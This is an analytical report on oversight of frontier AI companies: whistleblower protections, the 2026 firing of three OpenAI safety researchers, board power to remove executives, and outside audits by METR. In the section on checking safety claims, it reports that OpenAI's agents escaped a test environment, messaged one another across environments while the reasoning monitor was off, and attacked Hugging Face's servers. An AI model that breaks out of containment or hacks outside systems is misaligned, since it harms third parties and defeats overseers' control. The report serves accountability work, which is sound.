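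Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. An outside service takes anonymous reports, which go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who co-founded the company with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Complaints about Kaplan go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Either might handle a complaint scrupulously, but neither is an independent director. According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies, so outsiders cannot tell where a complaint that a leader lied about business matters would go.

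The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to Google's public code of conduct, but AIWI does not count the code as a published whistleblowing policy. Google's parent and Meta are listed companies, so they must give staff a way to send accounting complaints to the audit committee, but this channel does not help staff with concerns about a safety review. Unpublished policies could be better than OpenAI's, though AIWI thinks this is unlikely. Drew reported that when AIWI campaigned in 2025 for developers to publish their policies, an unnamed developer sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

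The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has also asked companies whether the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can investigate senior managers. According to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some companies answered that these staff can investigate independently and hire outside experts without approval. That would be a real protection if it works in practice, but the survey relies on the companies' own answers. A published rule that sends any report about the chief executive directly to the chair of the audit committee would be more convincing.

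### The exit agreements and open letter of 2024

Developers had published even less before 2024, and some of OpenAI's contracts discouraged people from speaking at all. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For many, this equity was most of their wealth.

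Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation papers for a related company that included the power to take back vested equity and had Altman's signature. The signature shows that he approved the document, but not that he had read or remembered that clause. OpenAI removed the provision and told most former employees that it would not enforce their promises.

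*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports that on June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former staff published an open letter on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that banned criticism, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

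The following month, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's contracts. In their press release, Luskin (2024) called the contracts illegal and said they blocked staff from taking concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, then wrote to Altman to ask how the company protected whistleblowers, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI had done.

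Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 is closer to the researcher's case because he had sent some directors a memo criticizing the company's security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It had also accused him of sharing a document with outside researchers, but he said the document contained nothing sensitive.

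In March 2024, shortly before these disputes, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, one of the reforms that followed WilmerHale's review. That October it became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. But it does not establish a right to speak to the press, and none of the laws discussed here creates the independent body that the open letter asked for.

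### The three dismissals of 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None had accused an executive of lying. Their case is relevant mainly because it may have taught their colleagues about the risks of speaking up.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job,"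 he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they said, she told the executive within minutes. They also said Balesni had kept his managers informed of his work with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

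The letter also mentions a rumor about a board-level memo that the three had supposedly shared. They said OpenAI never raised the rumor with them, so they had no chance to respond. They asked the company to keep its commitment to outside auditors and to write down how staff may work with the auditors, "so that no one has to guess".

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the particular violations. (Another report, mentioned earlier, said that it had found disappearing messages in their chats with an outside researcher.)

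Both sides could be partly right. A company that trains powerful models has good reasons to protect its secrets, and the three may have broken its rules while believing they were following normal practice. OpenAI may also have had legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. But its staff cannot tell from its statement which acts led to the dismissals, and people who don't know which acts are forbidden tend to avoid some that are allowed. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

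There is little evidence that the dismissals have silenced people. Most of it comes from the three, who have an interest in how others see their case, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Employees there had been willing to speak up before, and 394 of them had signed a petition on slowing AI development, according to the letter. But signing a policy petition with hundreds of colleagues is far safer than telling a director that the chief executive has lied.

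The dispute suggests a weakness in the protection SB 53 gives the hypothetical researcher: a company can defend a dismissal by proving that it would have fired the employee anyway for an unrelated reason. Vague rules on sharing information make such a reason easy to find, because almost anyone who works with outsiders will have sent them something that later looks improper. The researcher saw the board slides only because a colleague showed them to her, which may have broken a rule, so she should cite the slides by date and title rather than forward a copy.

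From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports that covered employees have made under SB 53. The summary may include figures, but a low number will be hard to interpret, as with any hotline that receives few reports, unless developers also publish how many complaints they received internally and how many of those named a senior executive.

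## Who can check and remove the leaders of AI developers

An employee's report about a chief executive achieves little unless someone can check it and, if it is true, remove the executive. Boards have trouble checking what AI developers' leaders tell them about safety, because the evidence is technical and secret and comes from people who work for those leaders. Boards differ in their power to remove a leader. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors could dismiss a chief executive against investors' wishes, whereas Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any Meta director who tried to dismiss him.

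### Why safety claims are hard to check

A chief executive might tell the board that a new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. WorldCom's auditors could compare a ledger with accounting rules, but there are no settled rules for checking this claim. Staff question the model and judge how useful its answers would be. If the results are reassuring, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have questioned it skillfully enough, and a director without technical training can't tell which.

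AI developers let few people see their test methods and security weaknesses, for the good reason that competitors and attackers could exploit them, so outside experts need a company's permission to help check its leaders. Inside the company, the people who run the tests and summarize the results for the board usually report to the chief executive, whose launch they might delay.

People can also misjudge a safety concern before it reaches the chief executive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, traced how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face's servers. In May a team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The software that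 monitors models' reasoning did not run on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and realized it only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

An executive who had assured the board in June that the test environments were secure would have been wrong, but not necessarily dishonest.

Directors will learn more from specific questions than from asking whether a model is safe. They can ask which tests staff ran and for how long, what result would have delayed the launch, and who disagreed with the conclusion. Dated records should exist for most of the answers, but the board still needs someone who can understand those records and does not report to the chief executive.

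### Five developers compared

| Company | Who hears safety claims | Who can test them independently | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can block the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee; the company's board | Outside evaluators that OpenAI admits | The company's board, or the nonprofit's board by replacing the company's directors | Directors who sit on both boards; in practice, staff who threaten to leave |
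| Anthropic | The board, most of whose seats a trust fills | Outside evaluators that Anthropic admits | The board; the trust can replace its own directors if they refuse | Founders and employees together, on one reading of the company's filing |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils; Google's executives; the board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Outside evaluators that Google admits | Alphabet's management for DeepMind's head; Alphabet's board for its own chief executive | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half of Alphabet's votes |
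| Meta | Executives and the board | Outside evaluators that Meta admits | The board | Zuckerberg, who holds about three-fifths of the votes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Executives and the board | Outside evaluators that SpaceX admits | The board | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes |

The third column is nearly the same in every row because independent testing still happens mostly by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies could escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but SpaceX did not. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful to a director who sees only the public version.

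Boards at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can vote to dismiss a chief executive, but a shareholder with most of the votes can then replace the directors. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX are both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so they could probably reverse their own dismissal. Alphabet's founders no longer run the company, and a chief executive who lost their trust would not have the votes to do the same. The head of Google DeepMind is even less protected, because Alphabet's management can replace that person without a shareholder vote, but those managers also want to release products.

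### Removing a chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The version OpenAI completed in October 2025 kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

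The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, attached conditions in return for not objecting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones:

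- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The chair receives the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets on AI safety and security.
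- Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the Foundation's board.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. OpenAI has not published the details of the two requests, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were.

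The committee's weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's work.

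The committee could fix this quickly. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, without charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for several full-time technical staff who report to Kolter and can open the original test records.

Overlap between the boards is harder to fix. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY also joined both in July. According to Not For Private Gain, their companies are significant OpenAI customers. Both men therefore do business with the company they oversee, though that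 doesn't make either unfit to judge a chief executive.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, seems to have filled the second Foundation-only seat. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

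Suppose the committee discovers that a future chief executive of OpenAI claimed a model had passed a test that it had failed. The committee can halt the model's release at once, but it can't dismiss anyone. Kolter can take the evidence to the company's board, where he has no vote, and the directors can remove the chief executive by majority vote. If they refuse, the Foundation's board can replace them.

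That second vote is a weak check because nearly the same people cast it. The directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can change the outcome only when the vote is close. Suppose nine directors other than the chief executive sit on both boards, two sit only on the Foundation's, and the chief executive abstains. If the nine oppose the removal by five to four, the other two can create a six-to-five majority for it on the Foundation's board. If the nine oppose it by six to three, the removal fails by six to five even with both of the other two in favor.

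The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions could also cause an argument. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count. If dismissing someone for a false safety claim does, the company's directors cannot consider the effect on the company's value, but otherwise they can. They should get a legal opinion on this before they need one, since a director who opposes a removal will raise the point at the meeting.

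The attorneys general cannot dismiss a chief executive. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights, but a change of chief executive does not require notice. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year, so state lawyers can compare what the company and the committee tell them.

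California's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having provided accurate information and omitted no material facts. So if OpenAI lied about something serious during the review, the state could have grounds to reopen the matter.

None of this would keep employees from leaving in protest, which helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023. A stock market listing could put further pressure on the structure. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI can't drop the conditions without California's written consent.

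### Removing a chief executive at Anthropic

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard its mission, and the trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. They would also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

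Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes a structure that gives the founders lasting power alongside the trust. The trust will elect a majority of the board and can remove the directors it elects. The seven co-founders will jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Employees who are not founders will receive shares that vote only on limited matters.

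Public investors in Anthropic will have little say. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, they will share 49.9% of the votes however many shares they own. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

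According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before the offering. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two seats that common shareholders elect. Yasmin Razavi held a seat that certain investors elect. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

If all four trust seats were filled, the trust's directors could dismiss a chief executive by four votes to three, even if every other director objected. With one of those seats vacant, the vote would be tied at three to three, and according to loops the chief executive breaks ties. A court might not let chief executives save their own jobs with a tie-breaking vote, but the trustees would be unwise to rely on that and should fill the seat before attempting a dismissal. The filing guarantees the trust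 a majority of the authorized seats, rather than of the filled ones, so the same problem could return whenever one of its directors resigns.

The directors would also need someone to run the inquiry. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and could not credibly oversee an investigation of her brother, so the trust's directors would have to form a special committee with its own lawyers. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee, which could receive the first complaint.

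If the trust's directors refused to act on strong evidence, the trustees could replace them. This is a better second check than OpenAI's, because the trustees would not be reviewing their own decision. But the trustees are also further from the evidence, and unless they hear from staff or outside evaluators, they will know only what the directors choose to tell them. Their share also gives them no power to halt a model's release, which OpenAI's safety committee can do.

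A dismissal could still fail afterward. The founders' share could keep the former chief executive on the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic's staff would have a formal way to fight a removal, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 could only threaten to leave. The Amodeis would need two more founders for a majority of the seven. Without a majority, the votes of the founders' share would follow those of public investors, who might care more about the share price than about what the chief executive told the board.

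Business partners would have influence too. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon and Google hold mostly nonvoting shares, but both also supply Anthropic with computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A supplier on that scale can make directors worry about how it will react, even if it has no vote.

Some of the rules are not public. *Fortune* reported in June, before the filing, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The author loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Anyone joining the board as a trust-appointed director should read that agreement first, because it may determine whether a leader's dismissal can last.

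### Outside evaluators and auditors

METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example of an outside check on a developer's safety claims. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI could automate AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) objected that Anthropic's overall argument missed an important possibility, that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. The review also cited METR's own findings that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like one Anthropic had used.

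Anthropic planned changes in response. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the expected new version, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another review if the final text changed its opinion. Directors could ask reviewers to do the same whenever executives revise a safety report, because the differences show what the reviewers had to correct.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR concluded that this report had understated the acceleration. For a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast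 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what staff could have done without AI, while METR compared the models' recent rate of improvement with an earlier period. METR's figure also describes October, and the pace may have risen since August. METR's criticism of the August report still stands, but comparing the two "twice as fast" estimates is not enough to prove it.

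An understated report does not prove dishonesty either. The employees who wrote it may have trusted a poor measure or been too cautious about a number that was hard to estimate. Proving dishonesty would require evidence that someone responsible for the report believed the true figure was higher. METR had earlier warned Anthropic that the February argument had a gap on this subject, which makes carelessness harder to excuse. But Anthropic gave METR the data that helped expose the problem, which a company trying to hide it would probably not have done.

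On November 10, in an amendment to its share filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So the company accepted the practical consequence of meeting the threshold without conceding that its current models had already passed it.

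METR has no legal right to enter a developer's offices. Anthropic agreed to let it in and could decide what to show it. METR then reported publicly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from Anthropic's own directors, who should receive the full version directly from METR.

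Illinois's frontier AI law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to test records could easily catch a false claim that staff had finished a required safety review. Judging the quality of the review takes much more technical skill, which few firms outside the developers have.

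Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason not to upset the executives. Without waiting for a law, an AI developer's board could have its audit committee choose the safety auditor, as listed companies must for financial audits. The board could also have the auditor send its findings to the independent directors and management at the same time, so that executives can't soften them first.

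Under a much earlier deadline set by the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors before they know the standards. A company could use that gap to agree on a narrow audit that leaves out what executives tell the board.

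An internal safety team is even less independent, because the company appoints its members and decides what they can see. It may find problems that outsiders would miss, but it will be a poor check on a chief executive who can read its reports first or dismiss its leader. A board could make the team more useful by requiring board approval to dismiss its leader and by meeting regularly with that person without executives present.

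### The argument over stronger boards

Supporters of powerful mission boards point out that ordinary shareholders have a financial reason to tolerate a chief executive who hides a safety problem, at least until the problem costs them money. Directors with a duty to the mission can stop a profitable launch, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Former OpenAI director McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business as the stakes for AI safety rose, Piedmont Exedra reported.

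The independent board of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has limited control over who runs the company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that this board would protect the brand's social mission. The merger agreement required Unilever to consult the board before removing the chief executive, but the final decision was Unilever's. In a March 2025 court filing, Ben & Jerry's alleged that Unilever had decided to remove its chief executive over his commitment to the social mission, without the required consultation. Unilever said that it had repeatedly tried to engage the board and follow the correct process.

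Critics answer that a strong board can do great harm if its members are inexperienced. OpenAI's directors nearly brought down the company in 2023 without hearing Altman's reply. Critics also see a problem with accountability at Anthropic, where the trustees elect their own successors. If they and their directors dismissed an honest chief executive because of a rumor, ordinary investors could not vote them out.

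Few candidates for overseeing an AI developer have every kind of relevant experience. Anthropic's trustees in October were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They know a lot about running and advising institutions, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than one for AI safety. OpenAI's Foundation has added Christiano, a safety specialist, but the two directors it added just before him were bankers with business ties to the company.

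The critics are right about the danger, but weakening boards would not remove it. At Meta and SpaceX, a chief executive who misled the directors could probably stay in office even if they had strong evidence. The directors at OpenAI and Anthropic already have considerable formal power, and they most need information that does not come through the chief executive. Even at $2 million a person, hiring ten technical staff to gather it would cost OpenAI's Foundation $20 million a year, about a ten-thousandth of the value of its nearly $200 billion stake in the company.

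To make itself accountable, a board could commit in advance to an outside review within six months of dismissing an executive. Neither the directors nor the dismissed executive could choose the investigators alone, and the investigators would publish a finding on each of the main disputed statements. Directors who knew the review was coming would have a strong reason to call witnesses and hear the executive's answer before they voted.
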